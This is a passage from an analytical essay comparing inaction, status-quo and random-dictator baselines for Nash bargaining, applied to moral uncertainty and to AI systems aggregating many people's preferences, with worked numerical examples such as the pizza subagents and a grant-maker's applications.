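Whether the lottery adds any protection depends on how much each party's pick is worth to the others. In the running example, with options A, B and C, weights of 0.25 and 0.75, and inaction at (0, 0), neither party values the other's pick more than inaction. The lottery is worth (0.25, 0.75). Bargaining from inaction gives (0.58, 0.75), so each party already does at least as well as in the lottery. Bargaining from the lottery gives (0.33, 0.86), which divides the gains differently but adds no protection.

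In the flood case, both routes improve on inaction, and the 99% theory would much rather have either of them than the flood. Bargaining directly from inaction gives this theory no chance of getting its preferred route, while davidad's procedure gives it a 99% chance. His lottery can therefore protect a party for which inaction is a disaster.

However, this protection against hell is incomplete if "worse off" is judged on average. Suppose hell is worth −100 to the rest and their favourite future is worth 1. A gamble with a 1/101 chance of hell and a 100/101 chance of their favourite future then has an expected value of 0 to them, the same as inaction. A dictator who wanted only hell would pick that gamble. Ruling it out requires every possible outcome to be at least as good for them as inaction, which is stricter than the Nash solution's condition on expected utilities.

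### When nothing counts as an improvement

Cederborg answered that among billions of people the set of Pareto improvements would be empty. In his example, two people are deeply committed to hurting heretics but disagree about who the heretics are, and everyone alive is a heretic to at least one of them. Any change that improves someone's life is therefore unwelcome to at least one of the two. Neither will accept anything in exchange, so there are no Pareto improvements and the system does nothing.

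Two people this extreme must be rare, but Cederborg thinks a milder attitude has the same effect. Someone might believe that a powerful AI has a duty to punish heretics, and strongly prefer a world without a powerful AI to one where an unethical AI decides the world's fate. If even one heretic objects to being punished, no powerful AI can satisfy both people. The preferences don't have to be infinitely strong, as shown by the 1% who valued the world without the system above 0.5.

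The obvious answer is to compensate the fanatic. A commenter who debated the point with Cederborg imagines nine heretics and one fanatic with twenty cakes to share. Each heretic's utility is the number of cakes she gets, minus any torture she suffers. The fanatic's is the number he gets, plus the heretics' torture, minus the number of cakes they get. Giving him eleven cakes and each heretic one leaves everyone better off than having no cakes, and is the Nash solution with equal weights. If he didn't begrudge the heretics their cake, everyone would get two. His spite therefore gets him nine extra cakes, but nobody is tortured. The commenter adds that fanatics and heretics already trade with each other in real life.

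Cederborg replies that some people would refuse any offer. With eight billion parties he only needs a few exceptions, and it would be surprising if there were none. The commenter thinks that reflection may dissolve such views, and guesses a 20% chance that they would leave no possible improvement. But the same commenter cites survey results in which over 16% of people agreed that they would like to make some people suffer even if it meant going to hell with them. Saying so in a survey commits people to nothing, and most of them would presumably accept the cake, but a unanimity rule fails if even one refuses.

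Changing the definition of inaction helps only a little. The commenter suggested comparing plans with a world in which the AI exists but does nothing, so that nobody could object to its mere existence. Cederborg answered that someone might not think an AI that never acts is in charge of anything. That person would tolerate the idle AI but still reject every plan in which it acted.

Ignoring hostile preferences doesn't solve the problem either, because people can veto an outcome without being hostile to anyone. Cederborg imagines two admirers of ancient Egypt who disagree about the stones of a ruined temple, which builders reused in a later temple that is now also a ruin. One man thinks that anyone with the power to rebuild the older temple with these stones must do so, and the other thinks the same about the later one. Each would rather lose the stones in an accident than see an AI misuse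 them. If each would still prefer the accident even if it were a catastrophe that killed everyone, nothing the AI could do would be an improvement for both men. *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* proposes giving people influence over preferences about themselves, but this would not obviously help, since neither man's demand is about a person.

The example matters because a rule for eight billion people should not let two obsessives block all action. The fault lies mainly in requiring that nobody end up below the baseline, a requirement that the Nash solution shares. The same problem arises on a smaller scale when one person weighs several moral theories. If she has any credence in a theory that ranks every action below inaction, she would have to do nothing, whatever her other theories implied.

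The system could instead count only some people, or only some of their objections. In the list, davidad asks for plans "as close as possible" to fair Pareto improvements, which would allow this. Cederborg thinks that relaxing the rule would bring the old problem back. He considers a bargain between a punisher, who regards half of all people as heretics, and an altruist, who wants people's lives to go as well as possible on average. No heretic is a party to the bargain. The only improvements these two can agree on make the heretics worse off and everyone else much better off.

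To illustrate how bad this can get with invented numbers, suppose that half the population are heretics, that each half has a wellbeing of 0 without the system, and that the system can raise non-heretics to 10. The altruist's utility is the sum of the two halves' wellbeing, and the punisher's is the negative of the heretics' wellbeing. With equal weights, the Nash solution puts the non-heretics at 10 and the heretics at −5. If inaction instead led to a catastrophe that left everyone at −10, the solution would put the heretics at −20. The altruist would consent because the catastrophe is worse on average.

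This is a serious objection to leaving potential victims out, but a weaker one to a rule that includes everyone and overrides the objections of people whose only loss is the satisfaction of seeing others worse off. Such a rule has to distinguish harm from offence, the same distinction that made the filter on preferences hard to define. The distinction may still be easier to apply here, because it only has to determine whose objections can block a plan.

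One can also accept that the set of improvements on inaction may be empty. In that case the system stays idle and harms nobody, whereas a failed bargain over a random-dictator lottery carries a real chance of hell. Staying idle is safe only if the world can do without the system. If another developer would otherwise release an AI that kills everyone, two stubborn people could cause everyone else's death by blocking the system.

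### Leaving disagreements alone

The original advice on extrapolated volition applied inaction to individual matters rather than to the whole future. According to Arbital, if people's extrapolated wishes don't cohere on some matter, the AI should ignore that matter. For example, people presumably agree that they don't want to be destroyed by a paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical AI that turns everything into paperclips, so the AI should prevent that. It should not intervene in the choice of pizza toppings, because people disagree about them. If the AI found no agreement on anything, the designers should suspect that they had defined extrapolation badly.

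This avoids the empty set in two ways. First, a quarrel about temple stones blocks action on the stones but not on diseases or paperclips. Second, coherence requires only that most people want the same thing, so a single objector can't veto everything. But somebody has to divide the future into separate matters, and a person who objects to any action by an unethical AI will object on every matter, so the majority has to outvote him.

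An AI can harmlessly do nothing about a disagreement over pizza toppings, because people can choose their own. But when one group's choice affects another, inaction can favor one side. If people disagree about whether farmers may keep pigs in cages and the AI does nothing, the pigs stay in their cages, as one side wanted.

Some decisions also can't wait for agreement. Arbital's page gives the example of two people who want juice when the helper can bring only one kind. The helper should bring a kind they both like. If there is none, it should look for a kind that one person likes and the other doesn't much mind, and flip a coin or something similar to decide who wins. Inaction is the page's general rule, but it allows a lottery when doing nothing would leave both people thirsty.

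## The status-quo baseline and entrenchment

Under the status-quo baseline, parties who don't agree keep things as they are. Unlike the inaction baseline, this may require action. For example, a robot has to lift Mia's vase off the belt to keep it whole.

Under a status-quo baseline, the Nash solution leaves no party worse off than it is now, so every party can veto a change to any outcome it ranks below the present one. A party's weight affects how much it gains from a change that everyone accepts, but it doesn't affect the veto, so a theory with 1% credence can block a change as firmly as one with 99%.

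### What the veto protects

The veto is easiest to defend when people have made plans that rely on the present state. For example, a woman might turn down a better-paid job because her employer offers a generous pension, and later share with that employer an assistant that handles the company's benefits. If the assistant could cut her pension whenever the employer would gain enough from it, she would bear a loss she never agreed to. With the status quo as the baseline, the assistant has to offer her something she would accept in exchange for the cut. The random-dictator baseline doesn't protect her in this way, because it doesn't depend on what she already has.

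The status-quo baseline is also easier to establish than the other two. The inaction baseline requires a forecast of what would happen without the system, and the random-dictator baseline depends on what each party would do with sole control. Anyone can read the terms of a pension contract, but they don't show how much the pension is worth to its holder. Observing the present state therefore doesn't by itself supply the utilities that the Nash formula needs.

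It can also be unclear what counts as keeping things as they are. Keeping a pension as it is could mean paying the same number of euros every year, or adjusting the payment for inflation so that it buys the same goods. *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo* (Dziuda and Loeper, 2011) reports that social security benefits rise with inflation in many countries, while Sweden and France tie benefits and the retirement age to life expectancy.

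### A present state of (0.9, 0.1)

Return to options A (1, 0), B (0, 1) and C (0.7, 0.7), and suppose that the present state is worth 0.9 to party 1 and 0.1 to party 2. Both could do better. On the Pareto frontier, the agreements that leave neither party worse off are lotteries between A and C in which C has a chance s between 1/7 and 1/3. With equal weights, the Nash solution maximises

(0.1 − 0.3s) × (0.7s − 0.1)

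The maximum is at s = 5/21, or about 0.24, where the parties get about (0.93, 0.17). From a baseline of (0, 0), they would get (0.7, 0.7).

Suppose the parties are two moral theories and new evidence changes the credence in each. The acceptable part of the frontier is a straight line, so the solution moves along it in proportion to the change in credence. If p₂ is the credence in the second theory, that theory gets about 0.1 + 0.133p₂.

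| Credence in the second theory | Result from (0.9, 0.1) | Result from (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | (0.96, 0.10) | (0.99, 0.02) |
| 50% | (0.93, 0.17) | (0.70, 0.70) |
| 99% | (0.90, 0.23) | (0.02, 0.99) |

Someone who goes from near certainty in the first theory to near certainty in the second hardly changes what she does, because the first theory can't get less than 0.9 as long as she has any credence in it. If she became completely certain of the second theory, the first would drop out of the bargain and she would choose B, which is worth 1 to the second theory. The last percentage point of credence is therefore worth 0.77 to the second theory, while the 98 points before it are worth only 0.13 together. People who take moral uncertainty seriously rarely become completely certain, so the evidence would almost never have its full effect.

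A status-quo baseline is hard to justify by appealing to settled expectations, because a moral theory has none, unlike a person who has relied on a pension. If abandoning an old way of life would break promises or disappoint people, the theories' utilities can include those harms, and there is no need to count them again by giving the old way of life a veto.

### The dispute over unanimity

Giving each person a veto has both famous defenders and critics. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock defended this unanimity rule in 1962. *How to Agree Without Agreeing* (van Elteren and Kleshnina, 2026) reports their argument that it protects people from decisions others would impose on them but makes decisions harder to reach.

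The danger they had in mind arises when, for example, three villages pay equal taxes and two of them vote for a project that costs 12 and brings 5 to each of those two. Each village pays 4, so the two supporters gain 1 each and the third loses 4. The project passes by majority vote despite a net loss of 2. Under a unanimity rule, the third village would block it. Buchanan and Tullock still thought that everyone may have reason to consent beforehand to majority rule on routine matters, because reaching agreement takes time and effort.

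The philosopher Brian Barry and the political scientist Douglas Rae criticised unanimity rules for giving the existing arrangement special standing. Barry imagined five people in a railway compartment with no sign about smoking, each of whom either wants to smoke or objects to others smoking. Under a unanimity rule, one smoker can keep smoking allowed against the wishes of the other four if it is the existing practice, and one objector can stop four smokers if it is not. Somebody has to put up with something unwelcome in either case, so the veto doesn't prevent people from imposing on each other.

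Rae asked which rule a person should want if she didn't know which side she would be on. Suppose each of the five is equally likely to favour or oppose a proposed change, independently of the others. Under majority rule, she gets her way if at least two of the other four agree with her, which has a probability of 11/16, or about 69%. Under unanimity, she gets her way if she opposes the change or if all five favour it, which has a probability of 1/2 + 1/32 = 17/32, or about 53%.

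The calculation assumes that an unwanted status quo is exactly as bad as an unwanted change. The woman with the pension could reasonably reject that assumption, because a change might ruin her, while the best proposal would make her only slightly richer. Someone whose present position is miserable could reject it for the opposite reason.

Compensation can make a unanimous move away from the status quo possible, but it doesn't settle who should pay. Suppose clean air is worth more to the objectors than smoking is to the smokers. If smoking is the existing practice, the two groups could both accept a deal in which the objectors pay the smokers to stop. If not smoking is the existing practice, the objectors get clean air without paying.

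Records of the Antarctic Treaty, under which each voting state can block a decision, suggest that vetoes favour existing arrangements. Van Elteren and Kleshnina compared 366 proposals made since 1991. They found that 80% of proposals to revise an existing arrangement led to a formal measure at the meeting where states submitted them, against 38% of proposals for something new. In 2025 the states adopted a revised management plan for one colony of emperor penguins while continuing to disagree about special protection for the species. The comparison of proposals doesn't isolate the effect of the veto, since revisions are probably less controversial. The states also deferred many new proposals, or agreed to them informally, rather than rejecting them.

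Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, compared majority rule with unanimity. The language model GPT-4.1 played three representatives, each instructed to get the most for its own group. In the 12 games where the groups' interests conflicted, exactly one of eight plans would have made everyone better off than the fallback. Over 24 runs under majority rule, the representatives passed 15 plans, all of which left some group worse off. Over 24 runs under unanimity, they passed two, both of which helped everyone. The veto prevented the harm, but in the other 22 runs the groups missed a gain they could all have had.

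The vetoes may not have caused that. In later games with another model, Qwen, the voters approved every offer that helped all three groups, but the representative who controlled the ballot rarely made such an offer. When that representative could see how many groups each plan would help, the number of agreements that benefited everyone rose from 6 to 31 in 60 games. Even picking a plan at random would have put a mutually beneficial one to the vote about half the time, far more often than the representative did without this information. These are small experiments in which a single model plays every role, so they are weak evidence about human committees. But they do show that a failure that seems to be caused by a veto can begin with the choice of what to vote on.

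### A committee inside one agent

Vetoes can also explain why a single agent gets stuck. *Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) describes a committee that changes its pizza only if no member objects. One member wants pepperoni, whatever else is on the pizza, and the other wants mushrooms. From plain cheese, the committee will accept either topping, because one member gains and the other loses nothing. After that, it won't switch from pepperoni to mushrooms or the reverse. It would accept a pizza with both, but if nobody offers one, it keeps whichever topping it was offered first.

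No utility function describes these choices. The committee doesn't prefer either topping to the other, but it isn't indifferent, since an indifferent agent would accept a switch in either direction. Economists call such preferences incomplete. Wentworth shows that a committee of this kind can produce any preferences over finitely many options, as long as the preferences contain no cycles. Each member scores the options, and the committee makes a change only if nobody's score falls. He suggests that people, whose choices often depend on their history, may work more like such committees than like agents with a single utility function.

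A commenter on the post proposed a weaker version, in which only the parts strong enough to block a particular decision can veto it. This seems closer to how people experience inner conflict. The part of someone that wants to play a video game may be able to prevent an evening of work without having any say over her choice of career.

Wentworth's larger example is a financial market. Traders make any exchange that leaves none of them worse off, but they never spontaneously redistribute wealth, so the market's behaviour depends on who was rich to begin with. Wentworth originally argued that such a system can be perfectly efficient, but this kind of efficiency is compatible with any starting distribution, however unfair.

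### Giving up vetoes in advance

Four years later, Wentworth changed his mind about the efficiency. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, imagine that John and David share a pizza and value the toppings as follows:

| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David receive random offers to swap their current pizza for another, and either can refuse. John vetoes a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a swap from anchovy to pepperoni. But both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. If each gives up his veto, they can swap mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni.

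Suppose they are equally likely to start with mushroom or anchovy, and then get one offer, which is anchovy if they have mushroom and pepperoni if they have anchovy. With vetoes, they keep what they have, which is worth 2 on average to David and 1.5 to John. If they sign a contract beforehand that gives up both vetoes, they end up with anchovy or pepperoni, which is worth 2.5 on average to David and 2 to John.

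The same contract fails if they are more likely to start with anchovy. If the chance of anchovy is 75%, keeping both vetoes gives David an expected utility of 2.5 and John 1.25. Giving up both would give David 2.25 and John 2.5, so David would refuse. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by adding a lottery, held as soon as the two have signed. John gives up his veto for certain, and David gives up his with a probability of one-third. They now swap mushroom for anchovy a quarter of the time, and anchovy for pepperoni a quarter of the time. The chance of ending up with anchovy is still 75%, but the other 25% moves from mushroom to pepperoni. David gets 2.75 and John gets 1.5, so both do better than if they had kept their vetoes.

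Both gain whenever David's chance of giving up his veto is between 1/6 and 2/3, so one-third is only one of the probabilities that work. John wants the chance to be high and David wants it to be low, so they have to bargain over it, and their baseline is what they would get if they kept their vetoes. The contract eliminates waste without removing the advantage of a member whom the vetoes already favour.

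Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge several assumptions. John and David have to agree about which offers are likely, since otherwise there may be no single probability that appeals to both. They also think ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade, which is odd unless someone else, such as a designer, sets their preferences in advance. If they think ahead throughout, a topping's value depends on what they could later swap it for. That value changes as they learn more, so the contract has to be a policy for responding to new information instead of a fixed ranking. The contract has to be binding, because David would like to break it once he has his anchovy.

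In a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley objected that the waste comes from considering one trade at a time. His alternative, the Caprice Rule, compares whole sequences of trades. It excludes a sequence if another available one is at least as good according to every member and better according to at least one, and it allows an arbitrary choice among the rest. An agent that has mushroom and can see that anchovy will lead to pepperoni won't stay with mushroom. The agent needs no contract, and its preferences can remain incomplete.

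Thornley also argues that an agent that foresees the offers can follow the Caprice Rule, while an agent without foresight never finds out what it missed and so has no reason to change its preferences. He accepts that a designer with foresight might still complete the preferences of an agent that lacks it. Another commenter suggested that the Caprice Rule completes an agent's preferences over time, because each arbitrary choice restricts later ones. Thornley agreed, but he thinks this could take a very long time or never finish.

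This is a good answer to the claim that incomplete preferences must be wasteful, but it doesn't help defend the status-quo baseline, because the Caprice Rule abandons the veto. An agent that starts with mushroom may take the anchovy and then refuse the pepperoni, since anchovy is David's favourite of the three. John would then get 1 instead of the 2 he started with. So the committee can avoid waste by binding itself in advance or by letting some members end up worse off, but not by giving members a veto over each separate trade.

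### Inertia under uncertainty

One person can also get stuck at the status quo even when her aims don't conflict. Bewley (2002), in *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, considers people who have a range of probabilities for an event rather than a single one. They prefer one option to another only if its expected value is higher under every probability in the range. His inertia assumption is that they leave the status quo only for an option they prefer to it.

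Suppose a woman thinks the chance of rain is between 30% and 60%. A bet that pays 10 if it rains and costs 10 if it doesn't has an expected value between −4 and 2, so she declines it. She also declines the opposite bet, which has an expected value between −2 and 4. To accept the first bet, she would need a prize of more than 23.3 for rain. She decides like a committee that has one member for each probability in her range and gives every member a veto, so the most pessimistic member can block a bet alone.

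Bewley treats inertia as an extra assumption that is consistent with rationality but not required by it. When an alternative is neither better nor worse than the status quo under every probability, he says it would be equally rational to choose the alternative. Inertia does have a benefit, because an option that someone accepts becomes her new status quo, so a series of surprise offers can't lead her back to where she started. But someone whose moral theories disagree isn't irrational if she changes course, so Bewley's work doesn't show that rationality requires a status-quo baseline.

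In one version of Bewley's theory, the status quo is what the person was planning to do, which may differ from her present circumstances. For example, a family halfway through moving house would keep to the status quo by finishing the move. This baseline would protect people's expectations better than keeping present circumstances fixed, but it would be harder to observe.

Inertia can hurt people who don't plan ahead. In an example of Bewley's, a man decides how much to borrow against next year's income, which may be low or high. There is a small chance that someone will later offer him insurance against a low income. If he ignores this chance, he borrows an amount that makes the insurance look unattractive under some of his probabilities, so he refuses it when it is offered. Borrowing slightly more and planning to buy a little insurance if offered would have been better under all of them,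 however small the chance of an offer. As with John and David, judging each change separately can rule out a plan that is better from every point of view.

*Rational status quo* (2019) models a kind of inertia that gives way to evidence. A person considers several theories, one of which is that her current choice is the best, and she sticks with that choice only as long as this theory explains past cases better than any rival. By contrast, a moral theory with 1% credence keeps its veto regardless of how much evidence counts against it.

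### When today's agreement is tomorrow's baseline

Parties who bargain repeatedly have to decide whether each agreement replaces the old baseline. If it does, their first agreement can be very hard to change. Suppose someone with equal credence in two theories bargains from (0, 0) and chooses C, which then becomes the status quo. C is on the Pareto frontier, so no later agreement can help one theory without harming the other. If her credence in the second theory rises to 99%, she still has to choose C. If the baseline had stayed at (0, 0), the second theory would get 0.99.

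Her choice therefore depends on whether she gets evidence before or after she first bargains. If she first bargains with 99% credence in the first theory, she settles on about (0.99, 0.02), and evidence that later lowers her credence to 50% doesn't change that. If she gets the same evidence before she first bargains, she chooses C.

Parties who expect changing circumstances to reopen an agreement bargain differently from the start. In *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo*, Dziuda and Loeper (2016) study players whose preferences change over time and whose last agreement becomes the next status quo. They find that the players disagree more often than they would with a fixed status quo.

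Government spending is a typical case. In a recession, both conservatives and liberals may want to spend more, and in a boom both may want to spend less. In ordinary times, they disagree. Conservatives may therefore oppose extra spending even in a recession, because liberals could veto a return to lower spending afterwards. Liberals may likewise oppose cuts in a boom, because conservatives could veto reversing them.

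The 2011 version models this with two players and two policies, left and right. In each period, a random shock affects both players' preferences, and the policy changes only if both vote for the change. On average, the right-wing policy is worth 1 to the first player and 0.01 to the second, and the left-wing policy is worth -1 and -0.01. The shock has a standard deviation of 1, and each player values the next period at 95% of the current one.

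Although both players prefer the right-wing policy on average, the second player votes for it only when its current value to him exceeds about 0.8. He tries to keep the left-wing policy as the status quo because the status quo matters only when the players disagree, and he is always the one who then wants the left-wing policy. The first player has the opposite bias and votes for the right-wing policy unless its value to her falls below about −1.25. Their current preferences conflict in 34% of periods, but their votes conflict in 77%.

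The biases reinforce each other. A player who expects more disagreement cares more about the status quo and so votes in a more biased way, which causes more disagreement. If the players are patient enough, this can lead to complete gridlock, where they never agree to change anything. The 2016 paper shows that this can happen even to players whose preferences are almost identical.

By contrast, if the status quo stays the same whatever the players agreed before, they simply vote for what they currently prefer. The extra disagreement comes from combining the veto with a baseline that carries forward, not from the veto alone. The model leaves out side payments, which would let one player compensate the other for giving up a favourable status quo, so the problem may be milder where such payments are possible. It also assumes that the parties vote strategically, which is realistic for principals,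 but someone who imagines a bargain between her moral theories can choose not to model them this way.

Making a policy harder to reverse can prevent people from adopting it. In Dziuda and Loeper's three-player example, the left-wing policy prevails 69% of the time under simple majority rule. Suppose a majority can still introduce the right-wing policy, but abolishing it requires unanimity. If the players voted only on their current preferences, the left-wing policy would then prevail 55% of the time. Because they look ahead, it prevails 99.96% of the time. The middle player almost never allows the right-wing policy, since she might be unable to repeal it later.

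Repetition can also give people a reason not to use their vetoes. In a model by van Elteren and Kleshnina, two members take turns making proposals that benefit the proposer at the other's expense. A member who vetoes a proposal loses 0.5, so in a single round she would accept a loss of up to 0.5. If a veto would end all future cooperation, and the next round matters 80% as much as this one, she would accept a loss of up to 0.9, because she can ask for the same amount next time. But the members may not want to carry out this threat, because after a veto the proposer would gain by making a more modest proposal, which the other would accept. If they are free to do that, the threat can't support demands above 0.5.

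Carrying agreements forward can benefit both sides. Bowen, Chen and Eraslan (2014), in *Mandatory versus Discretionary Spending*, compare two ways for two political parties to divide a budget between a public good and private benefits. In the first, spending on the public good continues until the parties agree to change it, while in the second it lapses unless they renew it. The first leads to more spending on the public good. Both parties expect to do better under it if they are patient, power changes hands often and they don't disagree too strongly.

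The difference probably lies in what the parties need protection from. In Dziuda and Loeper's model, the main problem is that circumstances change, and a lasting agreement prevents the players from responding. Where power often changes hands, a lasting agreement protects each party while the other is in charge. Neither case matches that of a morally uncertain person. Her theories' power is her credence in them, so protecting a theory from losing power would mean preventing her from lowering her credence in it when the evidence counts against it.

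### Loosening the veto

Agreements could have an expiry date. The United Kingdom's income tax needs renewal every year, and 24 American states have laws that abolish certain agencies after a set time unless the legislature renews them. Dziuda and Loeper support such clauses because they prevent today's agreement from becoming the baseline for later bargaining. In *Efficiency of Flexible Budgetary Institutions*, Bowen, Chen, Eraslan and Zápal find that either expiry dates or automatic adjustment to circumstances can make permanent spending programmes efficient.

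However, the effect of an expiry date depends on which baseline replaces the agreement. If C expires and the baseline returns to (0, 0), a person with 99% credence in the second theory can act on it almost completely. If the baseline returns to (0.9, 0.1), the second theory gets only 0.23, down from 0.7 under C, even though she has become much more confident in it. An expiry date can therefore make things worse for the theory that the evidence supports. It also weakens the original case for the status quo, because the woman who gave up a better job would hardly have done so for a pension that might lapse every year.

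Expiry dates may be difficult to introduce if everyone has to consent. Dziuda and Loeper suggest that people would defend their favourite status quo in negotiations over expiry clauses, as they do in negotiations over policy. Automatic clauses avoid repeated arguments about whether to include one, but somebody has to adopt the automatic rule first.

Another remedy is to measure every agreement from the same past state. Today's agreement then doesn't become the baseline for the next one, so the parties have no reason to fight over it on that account. If the date is early enough, they also can't improve their position by changing the status quo before talks begin. In Dziuda and Loeper's model, some fixed default always produces at least as much total welfare as using each agreement as the next default, provided it can differ between circumstances such as booms and recessions. If one default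 must cover all circumstances, using each agreement as the next default sometimes produces more welfare, though the advantage is small in their examples.

Fixing the baseline at a past state still lets each party veto any option that leaves it worse off than it was then. With a fixed baseline of (0.9, 0.1), raising the credence in the second theory from 50% to 99% adds only about 0.07 to that theory's utility. The choice of date can also decide who wins, for example when one family took another's land and the baseline could be set to the year before or the year after. If the baseline includes a forest that has since burned down, there may be no available option that leaves everyone as well off as before, in which case the Nash solution doesn't exist.

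One could also remove a theory's veto when its credence falls below some threshold, such as 5%. This would let strong evidence overturn the status quo before the person became certain. But it would make her choice change abruptly at the threshold, and it would depend on how she divides up theories. A theory with 6% credence would lose its veto if she split it into two versions with 3% each.

Agreeing on lotteries in advance, as John and David do, helps least with moral learning. Suppose someone has equal credence in two theories and expects evidence that will bring her to 99% in one of them, with an even chance of each. If she plans to act on the evidence from a baseline of (0, 0), the expected value for each theory is about 0.51, the average of 0.99 and 0.02. If she commits herself to C whatever she learns, the value for each is 0.7. Ignoring the evidence is therefore better by both theories'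 standards, and the bargain gives no extra weight to the theory that is true. But she wants to do what is right, so she has reason to reject an agreement favored by both theories.

Such agreements are more promising among people, because each person is protecting interests that don't disappear when the evidence changes. The five passengers might consent to majority rule before they know who smokes. Once they know, a smoker in a carriage where smoking is already the practice has little reason to agree. Party 1 is in the same position at (0.9, 0.1) and will accept a lottery over future changes only if it expects to get at least 0.9.

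## How the options and the scope of the bargain change each baseline

The random-dictator baseline depends on which options are available, because each party picks its favourite from among them. Adding an option can therefore change the result by moving the baseline, even if the parties would never agree to that option. The inaction and status-quo baselines don't depend on the options in this way.

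### An absurd grant application

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine a grant-maker, Abdullah, who is considering four applications: cash transfers to poor communities, leaflets promoting veganism, the local eradication of a disease that mostly affects humans but also harms some animals, and a migraine study that would inject rats with an enormous number of randomly selected chemicals. He splits his credence between a version of utilitarianism that counts all sentient creatures and one that counts only humans.

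| Application | All-species theory | Humans-only theory |
|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers | 10 | 10 |
| Vegan leaflets | 20 | 0 |
| Disease eradication | 15 | 9 |
| Rat study | −50 | 0 |

Both theories rank the rat study below cash transfers, so Abdullah should presumably choose as if nobody had proposed it. Suppose that he has equal credence in the two theories and that unspent money is worth 0 to both. Suppose also that he currently funds cash transfers, through a grant that will lapse unless he renews it. The Nash solution from each baseline is then:

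| Baseline | Value of the baseline | Nash solution |
|---|---|---|
| Inaction | (0, 0) | disease eradication, (15, 9) |
| Status quo | (10, 10) | cash transfers, (10, 10) |
| Random dictator | (15, 5) | 7/9 chance of disease eradication, 2/9 chance of leaflets, about (16.1, 7) |
| Anti-utopia, frontier only | (10, 0) | disease eradication, (15, 9) |
| Anti-utopia, all four applications | (−50, 0) | cash transfers, (10, 10) |

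Under the random-dictator baseline, the all-species theory picks the leaflets and the humans-only theory picks cash transfers. The baseline is the average of (20, 0) and (10, 10), which is (15, 5). Disease eradication gives the all-species theory no gain over this baseline. If the leaflets are funded with probability t and disease eradication otherwise, the all-species theory gains 5t and the humans-only theory gains 4 − 9t. The product of these gains is largest at t = 2/9.

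The rat study affects only the last row. Measured from (−50, 0), cash transfers win with a product of 60 × 10 = 600, against 65 × 9 = 585 for disease eradication. Without the rat study, the baseline would be (10, 0) and disease eradication would win. Adding an application that the all-species theory ranks last therefore lowers that theory's worst case and leaves it 5 units worse off. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt take this as a reason to compute the anti-utopia point from the Pareto frontier alone.

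Expected choiceworthiness has the same weakness if Abdullah sets the exchange rate by rescaling each theory's scores to run from 0 to 1. Disease eradication beats cash transfers by 0.70 to 0.50 without the rat study, but loses by 0.914 to 0.929 with it. He can fix this in the same way, by rescaling over the frontier only, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider the two approaches roughly equal on this point.

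The random-dictator baseline needs no repair, because a dominated option cannot move it. If an option is a party's only favourite, every alternative is worse for that party, so no alternative can dominate it. (A dominated option can tie for favourite, but it then loses if the other parties break the tie.)

### A new favourite

Suppose Abdullah receives a fifth application, for a campaign to close laboratories that test life-saving medicines on animals. It is worth 21 under the all-species theory and −40 under the humans-only theory. No other option dominates it, because it scores slightly higher than all the others under the all-species theory.

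The random-dictator baseline moves from (15, 5) to the average of (21, −40) and (10, 10), which is (15.5, −15). Disease eradication is worth 15 to the all-species theory, which is now below that theory's baseline of 15.5. The Nash solution is now to fund the leaflets for certain, at (20, 0). The humans-only theory's payoff falls from 7 to 0, even though the campaign has no chance of being funded.

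Someone who follows the whole procedure, including calculating the baseline, gets a different answer because of an application she rejects. This does not strictly violate Nash's condition that removing options the rule would not have picked should not change the result, because that condition holds the baseline fixed.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think Nash's condition can be disputed. They cite a suggestion by the game theorists Luce and Raiffa that a party whose best possible result improves may reasonably aspire to more. That improvement explains little of the change here, almost all of which comes from how bad the campaign is for the other theory. If the campaign were worth (21, 0), the all-species theory would have the same best case, but the solution would be about (16.6, 6.6), close to what it was without the campaign. At (21, −10), the solution would be (17.75, 4.05), and at (21, −26.2)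 or worse, it would be to choose the leaflets with certainty.

Hostility has the same effect, but there is none here because the all-species theory also counts human welfare. The theory really does rank its favourite option first, though a pretended favourite would move the baseline just as far.

It is also unclear why the baseline should depend on who happened to apply, since Abdullah could pay for such a campaign without an application. If his options include everything he could do with the money, he has to find the project that ranks highest under the all-species theory. How bad that project would be for humans may then determine the bargain, even if no one has ever proposed the project.

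Computing the anti-utopia point from the frontier doesn't help, because the campaign is on the frontier. That baseline moves from (10, 0) to (10, −40), and the solution is again the leaflets. davidad's rule does help in this case, because it lets dictators choose only among improvements on inaction. This excludes the campaign, so the all-species theory chooses the leaflets instead and the baseline returns to (15, 5).

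Inaction is still worth (0, 0) and the present grant is still worth (10, 10), so the inaction baseline still leads to disease eradication and the status-quo baseline to cash transfers. It is less impressive that the status-quo solution stays the same, because the humans-only theory would veto almost anything new. Even a sixth application worth (100, 9.9) wouldn't win the whole grant.

### One decision or several

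The options also depend on how much one decides at once. Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give $1 million either to reducing extinction risk or to helping homeless people. She can treat these as two decisions or as a single choice between four plans. She has equal credence in total utilitarianism, on which the donation matters most, and a common-sense theory, on which the killing does.

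Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use the anti-utopia point for this case. If Jenny settles the two matters separately, the theories disagree over two options each time, so the Nash solution is to toss a coin for each matter. All four plans are then equally likely. With the utilities Greaves and Cotton-Barratt assign, the average utility is (10 + 9 − 9 − 10)/4 = 0 for utilitarianism and also 0 for the common-sense theory.

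If she settles both matters together, the baseline is (−10, −10), and the plan of letting two die and funding extinction risk has a product of 19 × 19 = 361, which no lottery exceeds. This plan gives each theory its way on the matter it considers more important and is worth (9, 9), so both theories prefer it to the coin tosses.

The random-dictator baseline leads to the same two results. For the joint choice, it is an equal lottery between utilitarianism's favourite plan, worth (10, −10), and the common-sense theory's, worth (−10, 10). This lottery is worth (0, 0), the same as tossing a coin for each of Jenny's decisions. When a theory's value for a plan is the sum of its values for the parts, a lottery over whole plans is worth the same as separate lotteries over the parts. The scope of the bargain therefore changes which trades are possible but not the baseline.

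This gives the random-dictator baseline an advantage. When every decision has only two options and values add up in this way, settling the decisions separately gives each party exactly its baseline in the joint bargain, so bundling them can't leave anyone worse off.

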